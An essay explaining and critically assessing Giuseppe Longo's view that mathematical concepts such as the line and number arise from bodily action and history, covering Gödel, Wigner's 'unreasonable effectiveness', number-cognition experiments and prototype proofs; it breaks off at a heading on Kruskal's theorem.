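# Giuseppe Longo on the cognitive and geometric roots of mathematics and proof

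## What does Longo say mathematics is, and why does he think it fits the world?

Giuseppe Longo, a mathematical logician and computer scientist, has been asking since the 1990s where mathematical concepts get their meaning and why people can rely on them. He argues that the concepts grow out of bodily action in space and time, and that language, writing and centuries of shared use then stabilise them. He thinks that manipulating meaningless symbols cannot replace this process. This places him in the tradition of Bernhard Riemann, Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl, mathematicians who counted our grasp of space among the foundations of their subject when most logicians wanted to exclude it.

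Longo has himself worked on the symbol-manipulating side of mathematics. The profile *Giuseppe Longo*, from his publisher Urbanomic, lists professorships at Pisa in mathematical logic and later in computer science, a research directorship with the French national research centre (CNRS) at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and a journal on the mathematics of computing that he founded in 1990. Much of his technical work concerned the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions that can express both programs and proofs. He developed his philosophy partly with Francis Bailly, a CNRS physicist, and Arnaud Viarouge, a psychologist then at Vanderbilt University. He has also written with Ana Soto, a biologist at Tufts University, about what a theory in biology could look like.

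### Formalism, logicism and Platonism

A formal system consists of strings of signs and mechanical rules for transforming them, which a person or a machine can apply without regard to what the signs mean. Longo calls the basic step sequence-matching, which means comparing strings and then copying or replacing one. *The Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics* illustrates it with modus ponens, the rule that from A and "if A then B" one may infer B. If the string 1101 codes A and 1101→01 codes "if A then B", a computer can infer B without using the meaning of either statement. It checks, sign by sign, that the string before the arrow matches the string standing alone, then copies the string after the arrow, 01, which codes B.

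This is narrower than the ordinary use of "formal". When physicists say they "formalise" a process, they just mean that they put it into mathematics. In *Mathematical intuition and the cognitive roots of mathematical concepts*, Longo and Viarouge insist on keeping the two senses apart because their argument depends on there being mathematics that no formal system captures.

Longo (2005), in *The reasonable effectiveness of Mathematics and its Cognitive roots*, explains the attempt to reduce mathematics to strings of symbols as a search for certainty after mathematicians lost confidence in their knowledge of space. For two thousand years, people took Euclid's geometry to be the geometry of physical space, and the rest of mathematics relied on it. Then Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out how to study a curved surface without reference to any space around it, while Nikolai Lobachevsky and János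 Bolyai developed geometries in which Euclid's axiom about parallels fails. In 1854 Riemann generalised this work to spaces of any number of dimensions, whose curvature might depend on the bodies in them.

Gottlob Frege held that arithmetic is a part of logic, a position called logicism. He gave exact rules for "for all" and "there exists", and he considered even induction a logical law. Induction is the rule that a property holds of all numbers if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Frege's signs have meaning, but that meaning is purely logical and does not depend on space, time or psychology.

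David Hilbert's answer was formalism, which, for the purposes of foundations, treats axioms as strings and ignores what they are about. Longo points out that Hilbert was far from being a formalist in his own mathematical practice. In 1899 Hilbert had interpreted geometry in terms of numbers, so that any contradiction in geometry would show up as a contradiction about numbers. The consistency of geometry then depended on the consistency of arithmetic, whose standard first-order formal system is now Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for 0, "next number", addition and multiplication, and its main proof rule is induction. "First-order" means that its "for all" ranges only over numbers, not over sets of numbers, a restriction that matters later.

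Hilbert hoped to prove, using only finite, mechanical reasoning, that such a system is consistent and complete. A system is consistent if no derivation ends in a contradiction, and complete if every statement in its language or that statement's negation can be derived. A consistency proof for the theories of infinite sets would let mathematicians use infinite objects freely, because for Hilbert the existence of those objects means only that the theories are consistent.

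In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that this could not work as planned. He coded statements and derivations as numbers, so that claims about what PA can derive become claims about numbers, which PA itself can express. His first theorem, in its modern form, is that if PA is consistent, some statement about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Adding axioms does not help as long as the system stays consistent and a machine can recognise the axioms. His second theorem is that PA, if consistent, cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency. Longo (2010), in *Theorems as Constructive Visions*, also credits Gödel with settling decidability, the question of whether a mechanical test could tell provable statements from unprovable ones, though strictly Alonzo Church and Alan Turing settled that in 1936. Gödel's unprovable statement is interesting only because it is unprovable,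 and Longo puts more weight on later theorems about statements that mathematicians care about for other reasons.

Many mathematicians reacted to formalism by adopting Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us and that we discover them. Longo names Gödel, René Thom and Alain Connes among them. He has some sympathy for this view, since he agrees that meaning enters into proofs and takes seriously the common report that a good mathematician "sees" a structure before proving anything about it. But he wants to study that seeing as something people do, not as a glimpse of another realm. He groups Frege with the Platonists because Frege's logical truths also hold whether or not anyone thinks them. He objects that they all separate mathematics from the people who made it and then find it surprising that it applies to the world those people live in.

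### Mathematics as the most stable part of knowledge

Longo defines mathematics as the part of human knowledge whose concepts are maximally stable and invariant. An invariant is whatever stays the same across different actions, notations or transformations. For example, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter does not change when the circle is enlarged. He deliberately writes "maximal" rather than "maximum" because he is comparing mathematics with other human knowledge, not claiming anything absolute. He still held this view twenty years later in Longo, Sarti and Zalamea (2025, *In dialogo*), where his example is Euclid's line, which has no thickness unless someone changes the definition. A concept in philosophy, by contrast, can stay vague, and he thinks it often should.

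To explain this stability, Longo pictures mathematics as a space with three "dimensions". The first is logic, the "if … then" used in every proof. The second is formal computation, such as deriving one equation from another by rules that nobody needs to interpret along the way. The third consists of geometric construction principles, such as symmetry and connectedness. He associates these with Frege, Hilbert and Riemann respectively, and criticizes Frege and Hilbert for each trying to make do with a single dimension.

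The three dimensions interact. Someone singles out a regularity of space and states it in words. Logic and calculation then yield consequences, which also hold of space because the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods. Influence also runs in the other direction, when a bare symbol acquires a spatial meaning. The word "dimensions" is a metaphor, since the argument uses neither coordinates nor the mathematics of manifolds. But the underlying claim, that removing any one of the three makes some mathematics impossible to produce or to justify, is specific enough to be wrong.

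Bailly and Longo distinguish construction principles from proof principles, a distinction that runs through all of Longo's later work. A construction principle is a source of mathematical structure, such as order or symmetry, which Longo traces to action in space and time. A proof principle is a formal or logical rule for deriving statements, such as induction in PA. In *I rapporti tra i fondamenti della matematica e della fisica*, Bailly and Longo use the number systems as an example of construction. Repeatedly adding one and placing the results in order along a line gives the whole numbers. Ratios of whole numbers then give the fractions, and limits of fractions give the real numbers. The question of which rules suffice to prove things about these numbers comes only after they are constructed, and Bailly and Longo read Gödel's theorem and its successors as showing that the rules never fully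 suffice.

More originally, they argue that physics uses the same construction principles as mathematics, because physicists pick out objects and quantities by mathematical means. The two subjects differ in how they prove claims, since mathematicians derive results and physicists measure. Biology resembles physics in its method of proof but differs from both subjects in its construction principles. Longo and Soto develop this contrast at length in *Why do we need theories?*

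| | Construction principles | Proof principles |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematical structures and the relations between them | Logic and formal languages |
| Physics | The same as in mathematics | Experiment and observation |
| Biology | Different, and not yet settled | Experiment and observation |

Bailly and Longo add that both mathematics and physics have had reductionists: logicists and formalists tried to derive construction from proof, and positivists tried to derive physical theory from observation alone. The best evidence that the two subjects share an upper level is that ideas pass between them there. Gottfried Leibniz calculated with infinitely small quantities long before anyone could justify them. Paul Dirac used a "function" that didn't meet the definition of his day, and mathematicians later made it rigorous with the theory of distributions. Bailly and Longo wrote in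 2006 that Richard Feynman's path integrals worked very well but still had no sufficiently general rigorous treatment. In each case people used a structure well before they had the proofs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics begins from axioms.

### The reply to Wigner

In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner published an article on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences. He observed that mathematicians choose their concepts largely for beauty and convenience, yet physicists keep finding that these concepts describe nature with great precision, which he called a miracle.

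Longo argues that mathematics and physics fit because people built them together. Longo and Viarouge compare mathematics to bark, which clings to the tree because it grew with it. Longo and Soto write that speed and acceleration became scientific concepts when physicists applied the calculus to motion. Energy and momentum are the quantities that stay constant because the equations of motion do not change over time or from place to place, respectively. Laboratory instruments produce only clicks and spots, which physicists unite into an electron using a mathematical theory. Physicists thus used mathematics to define physical objects, rather than applying an independent mathematics to objects they had already identified.

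Longo says repeatedly that the world resists, and that we choose the boundaries we draw in it but not arbitrarily, so physics is not an invention. He compares this to the naming of colours. Languages divide the spectrum in different places, but the three pigments in human eyes make some divisions much easier than others.

Longo's reply works well for curved space. Riemann was thinking about physical space from the start, and in 1854 he suggested that matter might affect its geometry. Einstein could use Riemann's work partly because Riemann was trying to understand physical space, though it can look like pure mathematics that Einstein happened to find.

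Longo returns more than once to a more demanding example, complex numbers. They came from algebra, where the rules for solving certain equations produced the square root of −1, now written *i*. People calculated with it for a long time without knowing what it could stand for. Around 1800 they began to picture the number *a* + *bi* as the point (*a*, *b*) in the plane. Multiplying by *i* then takes (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), which is a quarter turn about the origin. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which takes (*a*, *b*) to (−*a*, −*b*). This is the same as multiplying by −1, so one can see in the plane that *i*² = −1.

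Complex numbers turned up in quantum mechanics in the 1920s. The theory assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each way an event can happen. Amplitudes add like arrows in the plane, so two of equal length pointing opposite ways cancel, and the squared length of the total gives the probability. Longo and Viarouge see no miracle in this, because a sign from algebra had gained a geometrical meaning and a science that needed rotations and waves could use it. They put two centuries between the plane and quantum mechanics, when it was closer to 120 years, but their argument depends on the order of events, which they have right. By the 1920s physicists already used *i* routinely for anything that oscillates. But this history doesn't explain why amplitudes should behave like arrows at all, since the plane in which they turn is not a region of physical space.

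### Where the fit weakens

If mathematics fits physics because the two developed together, it should fit less well where they did not. Longo accepts this implication and uses it in his argument, which is why he changed Wigner's "unreasonable" to "reasonable" in his title.

Even within physics, there are limits to what mathematics can predict. Pierre-Simon Laplace expected that approximate knowledge of the world's present state would be enough to calculate its future about as accurately. Poincaré's work on three bodies attracting one another showed that tiny initial differences can grow into enormous ones. Longo treats this result as a forerunner of Gödel's theorem, and Bailly and Longo extend the comparison to quantum physics in *Phenomenology of Incompleteness*. The analogy is suggestive but probably no more than that, because Poincaré's result limits what one can predict from imperfect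 measurements, Gödel's limits what one can derive from axioms, and neither follows from the other.

Biology is Longo's main example of a field that existing mathematics fits poorly. Longo and Soto argue that the objects of physics are generic, so any electron can replace any other, while an organism is the particular result of a particular history. Physicists also specify every state a system could be in, such as all the possible positions and momenta of a set of planets, before writing equations for how it changes, but evolution keeps adding kinds of state that were not on the original list. The small bones of the mammalian ear, for example, descend from reptilian jaw bones, and a biologist watching those reptiles would have had no reason to include "ear bone" among the things to measure. Longo also argues that physicists can derive testable properties of a quark as theorems from its mathematical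 definition, but that a mathematical definition of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, would yield almost no such properties. In work with colleagues, he says that the mathematics of living things has yet to be invented.

Longo overstates in places how poorly mathematics fits biology. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre and used them to calculate how fast an impulse should travel, coming within roughly ten per cent of the measured speed. Longo can answer that this is physics going on inside an animal, and he does allow for "mathematizable fragments" of life. But if every success counts as physics simply because it is a success, no evidence could refute his claim about biology. Another possible explanation for the weaker fit is that organisms have a great many interacting parts, which alone would make them hard to describe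 mathematically, regardless of who built mathematics or why. So the weaker fit in biology, which Longo's account predicts, is only modest evidence for it.

### Does the reply work?

Longo and Viarouge say that mathematical concepts are maximally stable "by definition". If so, the stability of mathematics needs no more explanation than the fact that bachelors are unmarried. The question then becomes why human beings have any concepts this stable, and why number and line are among them. Longo would probably welcome this rewording, since he answers with a history of how such concepts formed, but his explanation then rests entirely on that history.

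The definition is also hard to reconcile with cases Longo mentions himself. He notes that Augustin-Louis Cauchy confused continuity with the stricter property of uniform continuity. Cauchy's notion was therefore unstable, but it was surely mathematics. Stability also doesn't guarantee usefulness. The rules of chess are very stable and don't depend on what the pieces are made of, yet they describe nothing beyond the board. The reason mathematics fits the planets must therefore lie in the other half of Longo's answer, the building together.

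That half does not easily explain why some ideas turn out to fit things their makers had never seen. Longo and Viarouge dismiss Wigner's examples as "not astounding", which seems too quick. Wigner wrote that Isaac Newton could check his law of gravitation to about four per cent, and that it later proved accurate to within a ten-thousandth of one per cent. Quantum mechanics began from rules for simpler problems and then gave the lowest energy of the helium atom, where the old rules did not apply, to one part in ten million. We should expect a tool to fit the data it was built around, but these tools also fitted data that nobody had at the time.

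Antimatter is a still harder case for Longo's view, and Longo and Soto bring it up themselves. Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron has extra solutions with negative energy, which had no physical meaning until physicists used them to describe the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Longo and Soto credit this interpretation to Andrei Sakharov and Feynman, but Dirac had proposed the particle by 1931, and Carl Anderson found its track in a cloud chamber the next year. Longo and Soto consider this a model case of mathematics and physics intertwining. But the equation also produced these solutions before anyone was looking for such a particle.

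Longo answers such cases by comparing mathematics with natural languages. People made languages to communicate, and nobody calls it a miracle that they succeed. People carry words from one field to another and use them to organise experiences that the words' first speakers never had, and the language changes in the process. No language is complete, either. Longo tells of a friend translating a classical Chinese poem about a river, in which every character contained a fragment suggesting running water, an effect that no alphabet can reproduce. On this view, mathematics is also a human instrument, very good at some things and always open to extension.

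This account persuasively explains where the vocabulary of mathematics comes from. It shows why physicists so often find a usable concept already available, and it makes the long delay between algebra and quantum mechanics seem less strange. It does much less to explain why mathematics fits the world so precisely. When we use a word in a new field, we stretch its meaning and accept a loose fit. But no grammar has ever implied the existence of an unknown object that was later found, as Dirac's equation did with the positron, and nobody could have adjusted the equation to fit Anderson's photograph of the particle, which had not yet been taken.

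Longo could give a better answer than he does. Dirac's equation had to satisfy both quantum theory and special relativity, each of which already summarized a great deal of experiment. The extra solutions follow from those requirements, so the positron shows that the regularities people had built into the mathematics also held where nobody had looked. This removes most of the mystery about the mathematics, but it doesn't explain why the world's regularities extend so far beyond the experience from which people drew them. Building together cannot explain that fact about the world, because nobody built it. Longo concedes this when he speaks of a reality that "resists".

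So Longo has an answer to about half of Wigner's question, the half about why human mathematics contains the right sort of concepts. Even that answer depends on whether lines, numbers and symmetries come from the way bodies move and act, which has to be tested with evidence about animals, brains and history.

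## How do lines and numbers grow out of bodily action?

Longo calls the bodily action behind a concept a gesture, a word he took from Gilles Châtelet, a French mathematician and philosopher. A gesture can be a visible movement, such as a teacher's hand tracing a line that isn't there, or it can be purely imagined. Châtelet's examples include Archimedes in his bath, thinking of his body as a gourd of water, and Einstein putting himself in the place of a photon. Châtelet wanted to understand how people invent mathematics and physics. Longo also asks why gestures mean anything, and he starts with creatures much simpler than humans.

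### Meaning as a change in an ongoing action

An amoeba is always moving, and when it meets a chemical in the water, the chemical changes its movement. Longo thinks meaning begins with this change. He argues more generally that meaning arises only when a signal interferes with an ongoing action. He describes nerve cells in the same way, in which a discharge reaches a cell that is already active and the cell responds by changing its chemistry, its electric field and even its connections. Following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the physiologist Alain Berthoz, he treats perception as the difference between what an animal was expecting and what it gets. In people, the ongoing action includes taking part in a community that talks, so a word can mean something to a person sitting still.

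The thesis is too broad as it stands. A toy car that reverses when it hits a wall also has an ongoing action that a signal changes, and nobody thinks the wall means anything to the car. Longo says the action must be intentional, which would exclude the car, but he also follows Merleau-Ponty in treating movement itself as the original form of intentionality, which seems to include it again. He probably needs to say that an organism acts to preserve itself, so signals can be good or bad for it. He comes close to this when he notes that the living unit preserves itself while its action changes.

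### The line without width

Euclid defines a line as a length without breadth. Nobody has ever seen such a thing, since every drawn line has some width. Longo traces the idea to three bodily experiences:

- An animal chasing prey moves its eyes in quick jumps, called saccades, which run ahead of the prey along a path it has not yet taken.
- The vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear, helps the body to remember and continue a straight movement. (Strictly, these organs respond to acceleration and turning, so steady straight travel is the case in which they signal no change.)
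- The visual cortex detects a direction of gaze and anticipates how it continues.

The mathematician Bernard Teissier had already proposed that people identify the felt direction of straight movement with the direction of looking ahead. Longo adds the pursuit of prey. These experiences have little in common except that each has a direction, and he argues that memory isolates this direction by discarding the rest. An animal that remembers a chase to prepare for the next one needs the path but can forget the colour of the grass. The path has no width because it is the memory of a forecast, a route along which the animal expected something to move, and not of an object.

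In the primary visual cortex, neurons respond to edges that point in particular directions. Drawing on work by Jean Petitot, Longo reports that neurons whose directions roughly line up have more connections with one another, so activity in one prepares the next. This lets the brain join short edges into a continuous contour, sometimes where there is none. In Kanizsa's triangle, for example, people see the sides of an undrawn triangle because notched discs mark its corners. Longo finds the same ability in the cave painters of Lascaux, who drew bison in outline although a real bison has no outline.

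Longo calls the remembered direction a precondition of the concept of a line, not yet the concept itself. A wolf can follow a path, but it cannot state that a line can be extended without end or check another's definition. The same experience supports quite different concepts, so the choice between them depended on history. Euclid's points are the ends of lines or the places where lines cross. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor and Richard Dedekind built the line out of points, one for each real number. Some recent theories have continuous lines that are not made of points. For Longo, the line is first a gestalt, a structure that people grasp as a whole before its parts, and they need the gesture to understand the later definitions.

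Longo asks how one could show that Euclid's line came from bodily action, and replies that hardly anyone has done the relevant research. The physiology makes it plausible that animals extract directions from what they see and do, but it is little evidence of where a Greek definition came from. Blind mathematicians provide a partial test. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, yet he taught geometry at Cambridge and became Lucasian Professor in 1711. Tracking things with the eyes therefore can't be necessary for understanding the line. Longo can accept this, since he says that the line does not reduce to any single experience, and Saunderson could still walk straight and run a finger along an edge. But any one experience explains less if he allows many routes to the line.

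### Euclid's postulates as things to do

Euclid's postulates are literally "requests". He asks the reader to grant that one can draw a straight line between any two points, extend it, and draw a circle with any centre and radius. He also asks the reader to grant that all right angles are equal, and that two lines meet if a third line crossing them makes interior angles on one side that add up to less than two right angles.

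A modern textbook would replace Euclid's request to draw a line between two points with "for any two points there exists exactly one line". Longo thinks this leaves out something essential, because in Euclid the line exists by construction and is unique by symmetry. A straight line between two points is its own mirror image, and a bulge to one side would break that symmetry. A circle looks the same after any rotation about its centre. Right angles are equal because one can move any of them onto any other.

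The postulate about parallels fits this reading less well. Longo says having exactly one parallel through a point gives more symmetry than having none or many. But figures can slide and turn just as freely on a sphere, where there are no parallels, and in the hyperbolic plane, where there are many. Only Euclid's plane allows enlargement, in which a triangle grows but keeps its angles. Longo mentions this in a note, crediting Felix Klein and William Clifford, and this is the version of his claim I expect a geometer to accept.

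Proposition 1 of Book I constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB. One circle is centred at A and passes through B, and another is centred at B and passes through A. The third vertex, C, is a point where the circles cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around A, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around B, so all three sides are equal.

The objection, based on Hilbert's standard of proof, is that Euclid never proves that C exists. This is a real gap. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0), the circles are *x*² + *y*² = 1 and (*x* − 1)² + *y*² = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *x* = 1/2, so *y*² = 3/4, but no fraction has 3/4 as its square. In a plane where every point had fractional coordinates, the circles would pass through each other without sharing a point, and Euclid's postulates do not rule out such a plane.

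Longo replies that the objection treats lines as collections of points, whereas Euclid's lines are continuous from the start and produce a point when they cross. This is a good explanation of why so few readers worried about the proof, but it doesn't show that the circles cross. They do, because the circle around B passes through A, which lies inside the other circle, and through (2, 0), which lies outside it, and a continuous line cannot get from inside a circle to outside without crossing it. But Euclid never states that principle. Longo can explain why people find it obvious, and Hilbert was right that anyone who relies on it in a proof should state it.

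### What people and animals can do with numbers

Number, unlike the line, has been studied in many experiments. Longo and Viarouge begin with subitizing, the ability to see how many objects there are in a very small group without counting. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons tossed beans towards a box more than a thousand times and guessed at a glance how many had landed in it. He was never wrong about three or four, but began to make mistakes at five. In later experiments, people named the number of dots on a screen quickly and accurately up to about three. Psychologists still argue about the exact limit and its cause, but the effect is well established. Longo and Viarouge suggest that subitizing influenced written numerals, since both Roman and Chinese numerals use one, two and three strokes for the first three numbers.

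With larger groups people can only estimate, and their estimates follow Weber's law, meaning that how well they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Telling 10 dots from 20 is about as easy as telling 50 from 100, and much easier than telling 90 from 100. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found a similar effect with written digits, where people pick the larger of two faster when the numbers are further apart. Weber's law also holds in societies without schooling. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that the Mundurukú of the Amazon, whose language has no words for exact numbers beyond about five, could compare large sets of dots approximately but failed at exact subtraction once the numbers exceeded four or five. This is some of the best evidence for Longo's overall view, because it separates an ability people have without number words from one that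 seems to need them.

The infant study matters most to his theory, because he thinks of number as what stays the same across senses and activities. In 1983 Prentice Starkey, Elizabeth Spelke and Rochel Gelman showed infants of six to eight months two pictures side by side, one of two household objects and one of three, while a drum beat two or three times. The infants looked longer at the picture that matched the number of beats. Longo and Viarouge take this as a sign that the number concept is already invariant at six months.

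That is more than the evidence supports. In 1987 David Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that infants looked longer at the picture that did not match. Either preference could show that the infants noticed the number, but a theory compatible with both results doesn't predict much. Véronique Izard and colleagues got a clearer result in 2009 with newborns, who heard sequences of 4 or 12 sounds and looked longer at pictures with the same number of shapes. These numbers are well beyond subitizing and differ by a factor of three. So newborns probably connect quantity across hearing and sight, but only roughly, which is far from having a concept of exactly two or exactly three.

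### Is there a number line in the head?

Longo's favourite finding is the SNARC effect ("spatial-numerical association of response codes"). In *The mental representation of parity and numerical magnitude*, Dehaene, Bossini and Giraux (1993) asked people to press one key if a digit was odd and another if it was even, and had them swap hands partway through. The size of the digit was irrelevant to the task, but people were faster with the left hand for small numbers and with the right hand for large ones, as if they were placing the numbers along a line from left to right.

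Researchers have replicated the basic effect many times with readers of left-to-right scripts. One of its best-known features is that the side a number is associated with seems to depend on the range of numbers in the test. In the 1993 study, 4 and 5 were associated with the right hand when the digits ran from 0 to 5, and with the left hand when they ran from 4 to 9. That experiment had only 12 participants, but Roth, Caffier and colleagues (2025), in *One and only SNARC*, repeated it with 200 and confirmed the finding. They then tested 300 more people with better-chosen digits, leaving out 0, which people process unusually, and balancing odd and even numbers for size. They found that a number's actual size mattered as well as its position in the set. Longo and Viarouge had stressed the flexibility of these associations, which now seem only partly flexible.

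The effect is also an average. In *Influences of cognitive control on number processing* (2023), people took 851 milliseconds when number and hand agreed and 870 when they did not, but only 32 of 57 participants individually showed the expected pattern. Not everyone thinks a mental line causes the effect. *Walking to a number* (2024) starts from a rival account that doesn't require anyone to picture numbers in a row. On that account, "large" and "right" are both positive poles, "small" and "left" are both negative ones, and people answer faster when the poles match.

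The evidence about direction is mixed. Dehaene and colleagues found that the effect faded or even reversed in Iranians, who read from right to left, and *Mental Representation of Numbers among Iranian Subjects* found no effect in Persian. Hebrew speakers, who also read from right to left, showed no effect in the standard task but showed a left-to-right effect when they did the two key assignments on separate days. Other evidence suggests a bias that predates reading. *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture* (2021) cites a finding that newborns looked left when a group of dots shrank and right when it grew, and researchers have claimed similar effects in chicks and honeybees. Yet the same study found that Tsimane' adults in Bolivia had no preferred direction when they arranged quantities in order.

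*Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* (Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann, 2012) reports the most awkward result for Longo. The researchers asked Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea to place numbers on a line. Those who had never been to school had precise concepts of number, but they put the numbers only at the two ends. It seems that people can have exact numbers without a number line, and that they learn the evenly spaced line. This conflicts with Longo's statement that we all share the number line, and it counts against treating the line as the source of everyone's numbers. It does little damage to his claim about trained mathematicians, whose line he always described as the product of a long history.

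### The "abyss" between counting and number

Longo insists that the experiments do not explain the concept of number. He and Viarouge write that "there is an abyss, that of language and of history" between animal counting and the concept. Sumerian scribes used different signs for five cows and five trees, and he doubts that they had a general concept of five. A notation that stayed the same whatever one was counting came much later.

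The philosophers Doridot and Panza (2004), in *À propos des apports des sciences cognitives à la philosophie des mathématiques*, explain in more detail what is missing on the animal side. They discuss Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment, in which an infant sees a Mickey Mouse doll go behind a screen, followed by another. If the screen then drops and there is only one doll, the infant stares for longer. Doridot and Panza think there is a simpler explanation than that the infant has added one and one. If the brain keeps an internal quantity that rises with the size of a group, as Dehaene proposes, then the second doll raises that quantity, the sight of a single doll conflicts with it, and the infant looks longer. This explanation involves no numbers or sums. Counting means taking objects one at a time and matching them to something outside oneself, such as fingers or a fixed list of words.

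Jean Piaget's experiment with tokens, which they also describe, shows how much children still have to learn. An adult lays out six tokens and asks the child to put down as many of another colour. At four or five, the child makes a row of the same length, using however many tokens that takes. A year or so later, the child matches the tokens one to one, but thinks the numbers differ as soon as the adult moves the last token farther out. Only at about seven does the child see that spreading out a row leaves its number unchanged. Psychologists now think Piaget's methods made children look less able than they are, and that children reach these stages earlier. But understanding that the number stays the same is very different from looking longer at a picture, and is close to what Longo means by an invariant.

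Longo (2004), in *Cognition et fondements des mathématiques*, agreed with most of this. He added that neuroscientists who identify a concept with a brain signal repeat the formalists' mistake of replacing something meaningful with something meaningless. He also thought that looking for the brain area behind each number was a poor test, since researchers would either find one or keep searching, and so could never find a counterexample. In *Réponse à Giuseppe Longo* (2004), Doridot and Panza accepted that Euclid's first readers could not have understood "length without breadth" without the bodily abilities Longo describes. But they still wanted the history of particular theories. They argued that nobody could have reached the mathematical notion of a set a thousand years before Cantor, whatever their brains could do.

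Both sides also criticised *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez derive mathematics from metaphors. In one, arithmetic is motion along a path, with zero as the starting point, numbers as places on the path, and addition as walking further from the start. Longo likes the idea but thinks it leaves out both what bodies do before language and what people did over centuries. He says the metaphor of a repeated step that finally arrives cannot account for infinity without the long argument about it from Aristotle through Aquinas to Cantor. Doridot and Panza object that a real walker speeds up, stops and turns back, so nothing about a path suggests equal steps. They argue that we imagine equal steps because we already know that 1 + 1 = 2.

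I think that objection also applies to Longo's account of the line. Chasing, balancing and looking share more than direction, including effort, duration and a goal. Longo says memory keeps the direction, and I find it hard to believe he would have chosen that feature without Euclid's definition in mind. Evidence that animals, or young children who haven't been taught geometry, treat paths as having no width would greatly strengthen his account.

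### Frege's charge of psychologism

Frege would have rejected this approach as psychologism, the mistake of treating mathematics as a matter of what goes on in people's minds. He argued in 1884 that if the number two were an idea, there would be as many twos as people thinking of it. He also held that explaining how someone came to believe a statement does not prove it.

Longo has a decent answer to the objection that each person would have their own number two. He thinks of the number as an invariant that people establish together through speech and writing, so it belongs to no one in particular. His account of proof is weaker. He rightly says that experiments have replaced the introspection on which Poincaré and others had to rely, but a better description of how people think about numbers doesn't show that their thinking is correct. Longo and Viarouge themselves give an example of a mistaken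 intuition. People's mental number line seems to be compressed, with large numbers squeezed together, and as a result they tend to accept a series as random when it contains too many small numbers. We trust arithmetic over this intuition, so nobody concludes that large numbers really are closer together, and schooling gradually makes the spacing on the mental line more even.

So Longo can't treat an intuition as sound just because it has deep bodily roots, since the compressed line has them too. He would say that he relies on the mathematician's line, which language and history have already corrected. That is reasonable, but it means that much of the authority of the mathematician's line comes from those corrections.

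## Why does Longo think some proofs need a picture of the number line?

Longo also gives the number line a role inside proofs. His simplest example is a story about Gauss, whose teacher asked him at seven or eight to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Gauss supposedly wrote the numbers in a row, wrote them again backwards underneath, and added each column. For *n* = 5 this gives:

| | | | | | |
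|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Backwards | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The five columns add up to 30, so one row adds up to 15. The same argument works for any *n*, because one step to the right always raises the top number by one and lowers the bottom number by one. Each of the *n* columns therefore adds up to *n* + 1, and one row adds up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

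Longo calls this a prototype proof, meaning a proof for one generic case that works unchanged for every case. He takes the word from Jacques Herbrand, a French logician who used it in 1930. Pythagoras's theorem has the same kind of proof, in which someone draws a right triangle with particular sides, proves the theorem for it, and notices that the argument used only the right angle.

One can also prove Gauss's formula by induction. It holds for 0, since both sides are 0. If the numbers up to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, then adding *n* + 1 gives (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number. But Longo (2002) points out in *On the Proofs of Some Formally Unprovable Propositions and Prototype Proofs in Type Theory* that one must already have the formula to start this proof. Gauss got the formula from his own proof.

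A proof by induction often needs a stronger claim than the one to be proved. Suppose we want to show that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a square. Knowing that 1 + 3 + 5 is some square doesn't help with 1 + 3 + 5 + 7. The induction works only for the stronger claim that the sum is *n*², because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². Longo calls the claim an induction needs its "induction load", and thinks that finding it usually takes analogy or a sense of symmetry.

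Longo also claims, mistakenly, that induction can't be the foundation of Gauss's proof even once the proof has been found, because induction would presuppose the formula. A formal version of Gauss's proof would use induction to show that a list has the same total backwards, and that adding two lists column by column gives the sum of their totals. Neither fact involves *n*(*n* + 1)/2. So the example is good evidence about how people find proofs, but the finished proof needs nothing that PA lacks. To show that some proofs need more than PA, Longo turns to theorems that PA cannot prove.

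### Seeing a least element

Well-ordering means that every non-empty set of whole numbers has a least element. Induction follows from it. Suppose a property holds for 0, and holds for *n* + 1 whenever it holds for *n*, but fails for some number. By well-ordering, there is a least number *m* for which it fails. Since *m* isn't 0, the property holds for *m* − 1, and therefore for *m*, which is a contradiction.

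Longo thinks people accept well-ordering by picturing the number line, and he calls this a geometric judgement. He asks readers to imagine a set on the line about which they know only that it has some element *p*. Only the finitely many numbers from 0 to *p* can affect which element is least, and one of them must be the first that belongs to the set. He writes that this number "is there", even if nobody can compute it. The experiments on mental number lines give this view little direct support, since they mostly test how people compare a few small numbers.

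A set defined from a computer program illustrates the point about computing. For any program, the set contains 1, and also contains 0 if the program eventually halts. It always has a least element, which is 0 if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so no algorithm can find the least element for every program.

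This example also relies on an assumption that the picture does not supply, that each number is definitely in the set or definitely not. L. E. J. Brouwer, whom Longo cites for the idea that we get numbers from the experience of one moment giving way to another, rejected that assumption. His followers, the intuitionists, assert "A or not A" only when they can prove one of the two, so they would not assert that this set has a least element for every program. Longo accepts this and addresses his argument to non-intuitionists. But PA can express "this program halts", and it proves that the set has a least element without finding it. A proof can therefore mention something that nobody can compute and still be a proof in PA.

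### Kruskal's theorem about trees

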